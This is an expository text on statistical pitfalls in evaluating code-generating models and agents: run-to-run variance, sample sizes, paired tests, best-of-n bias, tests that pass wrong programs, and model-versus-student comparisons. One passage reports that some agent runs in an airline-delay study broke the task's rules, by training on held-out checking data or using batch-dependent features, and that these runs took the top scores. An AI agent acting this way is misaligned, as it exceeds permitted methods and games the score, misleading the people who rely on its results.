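Small differences can have larger effects when later tasks build on earlier ones. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) used Web-Bench, which has 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. An agent has two attempts at each task, and if both fail, it cannot try the rest of the project. The WatchPoint system inspects the application after a failed first attempt and gives the agent feedback for the second.

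Yang and colleagues ran the model MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0 with and without this feedback. Because feedback comes only after a first attempt fails, they treated all differences in first-attempt results as random variation. Those results changed between passing and failing on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and on 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another model, GLM-5.

These percentages include some real effects of the feedback. If feedback lets the agent solve an early task it first failed, the agent can attempt later tasks it would otherwise have missed, and any first-attempt successes on those tasks count as random changes. The projects for which the researchers switched feedback off give a cleaner comparison. In one that used the web framework Next.js, the agent solved half of the 20 tasks in one run and none in the other.

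The logs show several possible causes outside the model. Sometimes a web server was still starting when the agent tried to use it, so the agent received an error and looked for a fault that did not exist. Slow connections pushed some commands past a 60-second limit. Directory listings sometimes showed files in a different order, which changed the file the agent edited first. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to such events rather than to the model's sampling, but they did not measure the two separately. Both models ran on outside companies' servers, where batch sizes may also have varied.

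More recent models also score differently from run to run. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 32 web applications, with ten successive requests for each. Their main measure, Grade, runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much working functionality users would receive before giving up, averaged over users with different levels of patience. They ran seven closed models three times each, using the settings their developers recommend.

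| Model | Average Grade | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The standard deviations differ by a factor of ten, so an evaluator can't safely borrow one from another model. They are also rough, and somewhat too low because the formula treats the three runs as if they were every possible run. The usual correction for estimating from a sample would raise each by 22%. A language model tested the applications, so some of the variation may come from the grading.

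Grade makes early mistakes count for more than later ones. An agent that gets half marks on the first of ten requests and full marks on the other nine has a Grade of 0.50. If the half marks come on the last request instead, its Grade is 0.95, although its average mark is the same. This weighting is reasonable if users do give up after a bad start, but it means one unlucky early result can change the score a lot.

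### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two systems n times each on the same benchmark, and each system's single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each system's average over n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

By the usual 5% standard, the evaluator calls a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference Δ that the evaluator can reliably detect is therefore:

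Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for each system:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, so each system needs nine runs. The table gives the results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

| Standard deviation of one run | Runs to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
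| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. At 500 tasks per run, detecting a 1-point difference with σ = 1.5 would take 36,000 attempts across the two systems. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the calculation treats σ as known, and one or two runs aren't enough to estimate it well.

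Most published comparisons use far fewer runs. With one run per system and σ = 1.5, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, so only gaps above about 4.2 points are significant. A true difference would have to be almost 6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be real, but it is weak evidence that one system is better.

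When such a comparison does produce a significant result, it tends to exaggerate the difference. If the true difference is 1 point, for example, comparing a single run of each system can give a significant result in the right direction only if the measured difference is more than 4 points. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore overestimate how much new techniques help.

Jarmak recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would change a practical decision, estimating σ from a pilot, and then calculating the number of runs needed. If the budget can't cover that many, the evaluator should say that the comparison could not settle the question. When a test could only have detected a large difference, failing to detect one is poor evidence that the two systems are equal.

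### Variation between runs and between tasks

Repeating a benchmark shows how much the score would change if the evaluator ran the same tasks again. It doesn't show how much the score would change with other tasks of the same kind. If a benchmark's N tasks are a random sample from a larger collection, and each task gets n runs, the variance splits as it did for prompt wordings, with tasks in place of wordings:

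variance of the score = Var(p) / N + average of p(1 − p) / (N × n)

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs do not shrink it.

The results for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym give a rough example. The model averaged 34.4%, so a single result on a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs accounts for half of that variance, and differences in difficulty between tasks account for the other half. The table shows the resulting standard errors in points.

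| Runs of all 500 tasks | From repeating runs | From the choice of tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Going from one run to ten is worthwhile, but further runs hardly reduce the total uncertainty. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, according to Jarmak. Sampling even more answers would not have reduced the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

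The right error bar depends on the claim. An evaluator needs only the uncertainty from repeated runs to say that one system scores higher than another on SWE-bench Verified. The broader claim that the system is better at fixing Python bugs also requires including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Even this larger error bar is probably too small, because the 500 tasks come from only 12 projects. Tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other, so the full set provides less information than 500 independent tasks would.

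The standard deviations for *EvoWeb* measure only the variation between repeated runs. Nukrai and colleagues point out that these figures don't account for the choice of the 32 applications. Claude Fable 5 scores 0.694 on the benchmark and Kimi K3 scores 0.684, but Kimi K3 ran only once, so the gap does not establish which is better even on those applications.

### Comparing systems task by task

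When two systems attempt the same tasks, much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task first and then averaging the differences. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two systems' results across N tasks, the variance of the average difference is:

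variance = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / N

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Treating the two scores as unrelated leaves this term out and makes the error bar too wide.

Suppose, for example, that system A solves 70% of 500 tasks and system B solves 67%, with these results:

| | B solves | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A solves | 300 | 50 |
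| A fails | 35 | 115 |

If we knew only the two percentages, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points. With the results for each task, the standard error is 1.8 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the 85 tasks on which the systems differ, because the other 415 don't show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of those 85 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 50 to 35 would happen about 13% of the time. The comparison favors A but does not establish that it is better.

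A paired analysis needs each system's result on every task, which a published average does not provide. The systems must also have attempted the same version of each task. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one system received a modified copy of each project and the other received the original, so the results could not be treated as pairs even though the tasks had the same names.

Pairing results by task and repeating runs work best together. In a test by Jarmak, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The entire lead came from a single task, on which it led by 0.300. Jarmak then ran both configurations three times, averaged the three results for each task, and compared the averages task by task. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The task that had produced the original lead showed no difference,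 because that lead had come from one unusually low score for the other configuration.

These tests can give false confidence if one event affects many tasks. On Web-Bench, a single early failure can prevent an agent from attempting any of the later tasks in a project. In the benchmark's Next.js project, ten tasks changed result between two runs of the same model, all in the same direction. If the tasks were independent, this would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, so an evaluator who assumed independence would wrongly conclude that one run used a better system. An evaluator using such a benchmark should treat each project as one observation, which leaves 50 observations instead of 1,000.

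### Cheaper tests for small changes

Developers who change an agent's instructions several times a week can't run a full benchmark nine times after each change. Conn designed DeltaSelect for them. It selects a small set of tasks, runs each task once per version of the agent, and compares the versions on the same tasks.

DeltaSelect selects tasks using published results from the DeepSWE benchmark (not the model DeepSWE-preview). For many models, these results include four runs of each of the benchmark's 113 tasks. For each task, Conn repeatedly picked one run per model at random and calculated how closely those single results correlated with the models' scores on the full benchmark. Only 22 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of these draws. DeltaSelect ranks the tasks by this measure and takes the highest-ranked ones that fit the budget.

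It also gives a program partial credit for the share of the new tests it passes, so a nearly complete solution scores higher than an empty one. With ordinary pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks would have reached the same level of correlation.

Conn estimated how cheaply this method could distinguish Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. Nine tasks, costing $113 for both models, would be just enough for a significant result. The published trials cost $3,064, so Conn reports a 27-fold saving. But those trials ran every task four times, which a 20-point gap doesn't require. Running 109 of the tasks once each would cost $741 and give much stronger evidence than the nine tasks, so the saving from choosing tasks is closer to sevenfold. The nine-task result is a projection from existing data, and nobody has run the experiment.

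Conn used the method on eight tasks to revise a set of instructions for a GPT-5.6 Luna agent. Cost clearly fell, but it was unclear whether quality improved. The final version scored 5.9 points higher than the first (42.4% compared with 36.5%), but the estimated standard error of that difference was also 5.9 points. The total cost fell from $4.18 to $1.75, with a decrease on every task. If the two versions had really cost the same, the chance of all eight differences being in the same direction would have been 1 in 128.

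## What single, average and best results show

An evaluator who runs a model many times can report any one of the results, their average, or the best one, and these support different conclusions.

### One success or one failure

If a model writes one correct program, its success probability p for that problem, with that prompt and those settings, must be above zero. A single result shows little about how large p is, because a model with p = 0.05 succeeds one time in twenty and a model with p = 0.95 fails one time in twenty. Failures never prove that p is zero. Even 100 failures in a row only make a p above about 3% unlikely, and they give no evidence about other prompts or harnesses.

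A published success is weaker evidence if readers don't know how many attempts came before it. If a model's success rate is 1 in 500, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of getting at least one correct program. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine an extreme case in which a model ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. It could produce any correct program by luck, so one correct output is not enough to show that a model can write that program.

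Models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty answer extraction, and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". It recommends looking for a pattern across similar problems. If a model fails the odd-numbers problem from HumanEval, for example, an evaluator could try other problems that involve counting positions from zero. Failing most of them would suggest a real weakness, while failing only one would be a reason to check that problem's wording and tests.

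### What an average covers

An average describes a typical attempt with the prompts, settings and problems that the evaluator sampled. It may not hold for other prompts, as StudentEval showed with students' descriptions. Taking more samples with the same prompts does not show whether it does.

More attempts at the same problems also do little to make up for testing too few problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use a formula from survey research to calculate how little they add. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, when the problem comes from a varied collection. For estimating the average over the whole collection, n attempts at each problem are worth this many attempts at separate problems:

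effective attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In Brown and colleagues' records of Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, ρ was 0.47, so 10,000 attempts at each problem counted as only about two for this purpose.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

If an evaluator runs the same system ten times and publishes the highest score, that score will almost always exceed the system's true average. The highest of ten scores falls below a given level only if all ten do. If a single run scores below some level 93.3% of the time, all ten runs do so about half the time, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. For scores that follow a bell curve, that level is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On average, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

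With the 1.5-point standard deviation that is typical of repeated SWE-bench Verified runs, the best of several identical runs is too high by the following amounts on average:

| Runs | Expected excess (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |

A developer who publishes the best of ten runs therefore appears to lead an equally good competitor, tested once, by 2.3 points.

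The same bias affects the best of several prompts, temperatures or harnesses, although the search may also find a better one. Suppose that ten prompts have true scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the evaluator runs each once, with the same 1.5 points of noise. The highest observed score will be about 2.8 points above the average prompt's, but that prompt's true score will be only about 0.9 points above average. The search was worthwhile, but the highest score overstates the chosen prompt's performance by about 1.9 points.

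Averaging several runs per prompt before choosing reduces the bias. If all ten prompts are equally good, for example, averaging five runs of each cuts the expected excess from 2.3 points to 1.0. Running the chosen prompt again and reporting only the new result removes the part that comes from a lucky run. The prompt may still happen to suit those tasks, so it is safer to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. This works only if the evaluator doesn't try another prompt after seeing a disappointing score on the second set.

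### Choosing a program without the hidden tests

A correct program is still correct if it was picked as the best of 100 samples, whereas the best of 100 benchmark scores tends to overstate performance. However, it is difficult to identify the correct program without the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that knows those tests and uses them to pick the best sample.

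Codex-S's score on HumanEval rose from 37.7% with one sample to 77.5% when an oracle chose among 100. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, raised the score to 44.5%, achieving about a sixth of the oracle's improvement. Choosing by total log-probability instead could do slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because each extra token lowers the total, which favors short programs.

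Another approach is to train a second model to rank the candidates. In *Top Pass*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that users will rarely check more than ten programs, so a ranker should focus on putting a correct one near the top. They generated 200 programs for each of 165 CodeContests problems and compared their ranker with an older one, CodeRanker. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

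| Model and method | First program | First ten programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, random order | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| ChatGPT, CodeRanker | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| ChatGPT, Top Pass | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, random order | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, CodeRanker | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, Top Pass | 9.7 | 18.2 |

Ranking roughly doubled the chance that the first program was correct, but checking ten programs in random order still solved more problems than taking the ranker's first choice. The evidence that Top Pass is better than CodeRanker is weaker, because the reported 32.9% improvement with DeepSeek-Coder is the difference between 16 problems and 12.

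*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate of an actual selection method. For Codex-S with the log-probability rule, the gap is 33 points. The paper's method, Weaver, combines the scores of many language models acting as judges, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver matched the accuracy of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, on a set of mathematics and reasoning tasks. These results suggest that better selection can find much of what an oracle would, but they do not show how well Weaver would choose between programs.

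### When the most common answer is wrong

In majority voting, the system samples many answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no judge. This assumes that correct answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. Two working programs seldom have identical text, so the system has to compare programs by their behavior. It can run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs.

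Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will be the most common one in a large enough set of samples, so it will win a vote among them. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, that answer will win instead, and taking more samples makes this more likely. In both cases, the chance that at least one sample is correct approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

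Bay and Yearick measured the difference on 500 competition mathematics problems, using records of 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45%, and nearly all of that gain came within the first 64 attempts. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems. Only 20% of the problems had a success probability above one half, but voting also worked on many of the others because the wrong answers were scattered.

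Taking more samples made voting less accurate only on problems where the most common answer was wrong. Average accuracy levelled off without noticeably falling. The stronger Llama-3-8B had a smaller gap between voting and its best attempt on easier school mathematics problems, where voting reached 87% and at least one attempt was correct on nearly every problem.

Voting on programs is likely to fail in the same way when a model repeatedly misreads a task. For example, GPT-4o's ten failed attempts at comparing the lengths of matrix rows shared some mistakes. A test suite avoids this problem because it rejects a wrong program no matter how often the model writes it, provided the tests can detect the error.

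### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that HumanEval's tests missed many errors. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which in Python does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because their numbers happened to come out in the right order. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

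To create HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest difficult inputs for each problem, then altered these automatically to produce many more. This raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than ten to 764. They checked each program by comparing its output with that of a reference solution. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but scored higher on the new ones.

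The problem grows when someone keeps generating programs until one passes. Stroebl and colleagues showed that the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts, even though a model is no more likely to make a mistake on its hundredth attempt than on its first. The model solves the easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

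In an imaginary benchmark, half the problems are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, each program has an 80% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. On a hard problem, these chances are 1% and 2%. The user accepts the first program that passes. In the last column, an accepted program scores 1 if it is correct and −4 if it is wrong, with no deduction for the number of attempts.

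| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.5% | 1.5% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 48.6% | 2.6% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 53.8% | 9.4% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 65.3% | 32.4% | −0.64 |

A pass@100 score based on these tests would be 97.6%, but the user ends up with a correct program only 65.3% of the time. The user benefits most from two attempts, and by 100 attempts would be better off not using the model.

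Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in real samples. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept programs and the larger HumanEval+ suite to decide which were correct. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the reward for accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. The best limit varied considerably with the model and the penalty. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

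Weaker models also had more wrong programs among those that passed the tests, which limits how much repeated sampling can improve their accuracy. If only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, even unlimited attempts cannot match a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Several of the weaker models fell short of GPT-4o in this way. A better test suite would raise the limit, so the result depends on HumanEval's tests as well as the models.

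### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied single, average and best results by repeating one task hundreds of times. Each time, an agent received a working program that predicts which US airline flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it. It could train the predictor on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check the results on 100,000 from 2006. The researchers scored the final program on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight as riskier than a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

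The main experiment tested three agents with each of two models, running each pairing 52 times. The averages and standard deviations below exclude runs that broke the task's rules.

| Agent and model | Average AUC | Standard deviation | Runs that broke a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 5 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 1 |
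| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 3 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 1 |

The highest and lowest averages differ by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of a single pairing, so a small comparison can easily pick the wrong agent. The researchers took every possible set of three runs that followed the rules from each pairing and compared agents that used the same model. The agent with the lower overall average had the higher three-run average in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. Chance typically separates two three-run averages by about 0.009, while the largest true gap between agents on the same model was probably around 0.005. Detecting the observed differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

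Changing to the larger GLM-5.3 model raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but comparing one run of each model would still have favored the smaller one 28% of the time. Three runs were enough to show a much larger difference in cost between pi and Claude Code on another model. The estimated cost per run was $0.05 to $0.11 with pi and $1.21 to $2.95 with Claude Code, mainly because caching hardly worked for Claude Code on that model.

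Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained the predictor on the 2006 flights, which were meant only for checking. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to score, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. None of the agents saw the hidden flights, and training on more recent data may really have improved the predictions. But a team that had forbidden these methods could not use the programs. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the pairings' averages.

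The risk of choosing by score alone is therefore higher than the overall rate of 3%. If a team drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the highest-scoring one, it would choose a rule-breaking program at least 20% of the time. With fifty runs, the figure would be 68%.

Repeated attempts become useful when they are first checked for compliance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one with the best score on the 2006 checking data. On the hidden flights, the median score of the chosen program was 0.0081 higher than that of a single attempt, with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. Ten attempts raised the gain to 0.0136. Most of the benefit was protection against a bad run, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

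The team chooses a program with one set of flights and measures it with another, so this gain does not come from the bias of the maximum. The chosen program also keeps its quality, whereas a lucky benchmark score does not improve an agent's next run. The same three attempts can therefore be enough to find a good program but far too few to tell which agent is better.

Much of the improvement, however, was specific to 2006. On flights from 2007, the agents' average gain over the original program shrank from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and the benefit of choosing from three attempts shrank from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Using separate data from the same year removed the selection bias but didn't show how the program would perform later. The study also covers only one task, and the researchers designed the selection rule after scoring the runs, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere.

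### What it means to say that a model can do something

Whether a model "can" write a program depends on how high a success probability we require. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's ability only if the success probability reaches a chosen minimum, to exclude lucky guesses. Codex's success probability on the odd-numbers problem was 0.17, so by this standard it can solve the problem if the minimum is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. Whether a model reaches the minimum also depends on the conditions under which the evaluator measures the probability.

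Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software. Their use of "tries" doesn't assume that a model has intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for the output is that the model was aiming at that task.

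They suggest checking this by changing the input. The answer should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. For example, a user might tell a model to answer 57 to every question and then ask for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it was not adding. A programming benchmark could detect memorized fixes in the same way. The evaluator would alter a bug so that the published fix no longer works, then see whether the model adapts its repair. The evaluator would have to compare what the programs do rather than their text, because the text of sampled programs differs even when the prompt stays the same.

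This definition suits a researcher comparing what different models have learned, because it doesn't penalize a model for a prompt that doesn't suit it. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should give each model the conditions under which it does best. But any set of conditions that produces reliable success passes their test, so an evaluator who tries enough of them may find one that only looks reliable by chance. The winning conditions, like a winning prompt, therefore need a fresh test.

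A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most that determined users could get out of it, since they may have better tools, more money and more patience than the evaluator. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful abilities, success in even one situation may be a concern. Counting a single success as ability also suits a company that can check many programs automatically. On the string problem, which Codex solved once in 200 attempts, 1,000 attempts would produce about five correct programs, and a sound test suite could pick them out from the rest.

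Arguably, Codex cannot reliably solve this problem, but a system built from Codex and a test suite can. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest treating a model with sufficiently complex software around it as a new model. A high result after a thorough search is good evidence of ability, but a low one may mean only that the search missed something, such as a thinking mode.

A teacher choosing a tool for a class needs to know how many students would get a working program from it. In StudentEval, one student's description of the numbers-to-letters problem produced a correct program 80% of the time, and another's never did. Codex could solve the problem by Harding and Sharadin's definition, but the teacher can't infer from this how many students would succeed. The teacher needs an average over prompts from similar students, using the product's own settings and the number of answers a student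 would check. This average can change when the students gain experience or the provider changes the product, even if the model stays the same.

The output users see can also be a poor guide to a model's risks. Harding and Sharadin discuss a product with a filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The model inside the product can still produce harmful material. Anyone could run the model without the filter if its weights were released, so a company deciding whether to release them would have to test the unfiltered model.

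## Comparing models with programming students

A student's exam mark usually comes from one sitting, under rules that apply to the whole class. Researchers who give a model the same exam have to decide how many attempts it gets, what help it receives and which of its answers count. Most of the well-known comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models that are long out of date, but they still show how much these decisions can change a model's rank in a class.

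### Repeated attempts and reworded questions

In one of the earliest comparisons, *The Robots Are Coming* (2022), Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex 23 questions from two exams in an introductory programming course. Codex solved about half of them on its first attempt, according to *Conversing with Copilot* by Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2022). It could make up to ten attempts per question, with a penalty for failed ones, and eventually solved 18 of the 23. Under these rules, it scored at the 75th percentile of students who had taken the exams.

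Prather, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *The Robots are Here*, repeated the test with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot. They generated up to ten programs per question, stopping at the first that passed. If a program had only a trivial fault, such as a missing full stop in its printed output, they corrected it by hand and counted the correction as another attempt. The table divides the 23 exam questions by how each model solved them.

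| Model | First program passed | First program passed after a trivial correction | Later attempt passed | Not solved in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Copilot | 16 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Prather and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 would have been one of the top students in the class. That rank depends on allowing repeated attempts and corrections. GPT-4's first program passed unchanged on 70% of the questions, the same share as Copilot's.

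Denny and colleagues studied what happens when a person rewords the question after a failure. They gave Copilot 166 Python exercises from a public practice site, and it solved 79 (47.6%) from the original descriptions. For the other 87, two of the researchers looked at the failing tests, added comments to the description, and tried again until the program passed or they could think of nothing more to clarify. Copilot solved another 53 exercises this way, bringing the total to 79.5%.

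One exercise asks for the average length of those strings in a list that contain a given substring. Copilot's first program counted the right strings but then did meaningless arithmetic. The researchers added three lines to the prompt, telling it to count the matching strings, add up their lengths, and divide the total by the count, and the next program worked. Additions that resembled pseudocode tended to succeed most often, so the person was supplying much of the algorithm that the exercise was meant to test.

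Some of the 53 might have been solved without any rewording, because each new description came with a new sample. If Copilot had a success probability of 0.2 on each of the 87 exercises, four more samples from the original descriptions would have solved about 59% of them, close to the 61% solved after rewording. Prather and colleagues noticed that Copilot's suggestions varied less than those of the GPT models, so resampling might have solved fewer in practice. Denny and colleagues did not resample the unchanged descriptions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from rewording and how much from resampling.

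### Hints that the class did not get

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?*, treated ChatGPT as a student in a second-year university course on OCaml, a programming language built around functions. The course had ten homework assignments, a midterm and a final exam. They asked ChatGPT each question five times and averaged the marks. Teaching assistants marked its exam answers by the same criteria as the students'. Without help, ChatGPT ranked 220th of 314.

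The researchers then returned to the questions on which ChatGPT had lost marks and helped it by paraphrasing the question, giving hints, showing a worked example or supplying test cases. This help raised its rank to 155th and its final exam mark from 64.4% to 81.0%.

Retrying only the imperfect answers means the mark can rise but not fall. In helping ChatGPT, the researchers also told it when it was wrong, feedback that students in the exam hall did not get. In one multiple-choice question with six options, ChatGPT chose B. The researchers replied that this was incorrect and reminded it that OCaml numbers list items from zero, and it then chose the right answer, C.

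Some of the help corrected a misunderstanding instead of supplying an answer. The course defined Church numerals, a way of representing numbers as functions, with two arguments in the opposite order from usual. ChatGPT kept using the standard definition until the researchers renamed them "Charles numerals". The assisted result is useful to a teacher who wants to know what ChatGPT can do with expert guidance. However, ChatGPT's rank of 155th compares its assisted work with that of 314 students who had no such help during the exam.

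### The Durham physics course

*A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024) used a ten-week Python course for physics and natural sciences students at Durham University. The course's eight assignments include 14 plots, on topics such as numerical integration and random walks. The researchers collected each set of 14 plots into a report, with 50 reports from students and 50 that involved AI. Three markers graded all 100 reports without being told who had made them, giving each plot up to five points.

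| Source of the report | Reports | Average mark (%) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 50 | 91.9 or 91.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 with prompt engineering | 10 | 81.1 | 0.8 |
| Mixture of student and GPT-4 plots | 10 | 76.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, raw | 10 | 71.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with prompt engineering | 10 | 48.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5, raw | 10 | 30.9 | 1.2 |

The paper gives the student average as 91.9% in its abstract and 91.1% in its main text, so the students outscored the best AI category by 10 or 11 points. Either gap is far larger than the standard errors.

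Even the "raw" prompts took a good deal of preparation. Each assignment begins with functions for the student to write, which are graded automatically and count for 30% to 60% of the marks. The researchers filled in these functions correctly before giving the assignment to the models. A student who made a mistake in one of them might have plotted the wrong numbers, but the models always started from working code. The prompt-engineered versions also simplified the definitions, removed irrelevant text, stated the aim of each plot and suggested how to make it clear. These changes raised GPT-4's score by 9 points and GPT-3.5's by 18.

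The researchers also ran each request in a loop until they had enough plots for ten reports. The loop tried again whenever a response caused an error and produced no image, and the researchers discarded blank figures. The marks therefore measure only the quality of the plots that were produced. The researchers do not report how many attempts failed. If a fifth of GPT-4's raw attempts had produced nothing and scored zero, its average would have been about 58% instead of 71.9%. Rerunning a broken script is reasonable, since students do it too, but the marks then reflect what a user gets after retrying, rather than from a single response.

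Other features worked against the models. They never saw their own plots, and the markers noticed slightly misaligned text and odd font sizes that a student would probably have spotted and fixed. Although the names were hidden, the markers guessed correctly 85.3% of the time whether a report was human or AI work, so their suspicions may have affected the marks.

The result for the mixed reports is hard to explain. About half of their plots came from five students and the rest from GPT-4 with prompt engineering, so we would expect an average of about 86%, but they averaged 76.0%. If the GPT-4 half earned its usual 81.1%, the student half must have averaged only 71%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the quality of the sampled student work varied. But a standard error of 0.4 implies that student marks had a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so five students would be extremely unlikely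 to average 20 points below the class by chance. The markers may have disliked reports that mixed two styles, or the GPT-4 plots in this group may have been worse than usual.

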